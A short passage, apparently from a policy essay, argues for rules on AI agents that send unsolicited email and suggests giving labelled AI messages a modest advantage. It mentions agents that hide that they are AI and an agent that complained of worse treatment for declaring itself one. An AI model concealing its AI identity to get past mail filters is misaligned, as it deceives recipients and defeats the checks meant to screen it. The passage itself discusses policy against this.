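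That is a good argument against relying on these limits to stop crime, but most of the senders described here were not criminals. Sage and iLands changed their practices after people complained. Operators like these respond to clear rules and would have bothered fewer people if the rules had existed earlier.

Labelling rules can backfire if mail providers send every labelled AI message to the junk folder, because operators will learn to leave the label off. Tenner, the agent that wrote to Bruce Schneier, complained that websites already treated it no better for declaring itself an AI. Providers could avoid this problem by giving labelled messages a modest advantage, such as a separate folder that people check, and treating agents that hide that they are AI like any other suspicious sender.
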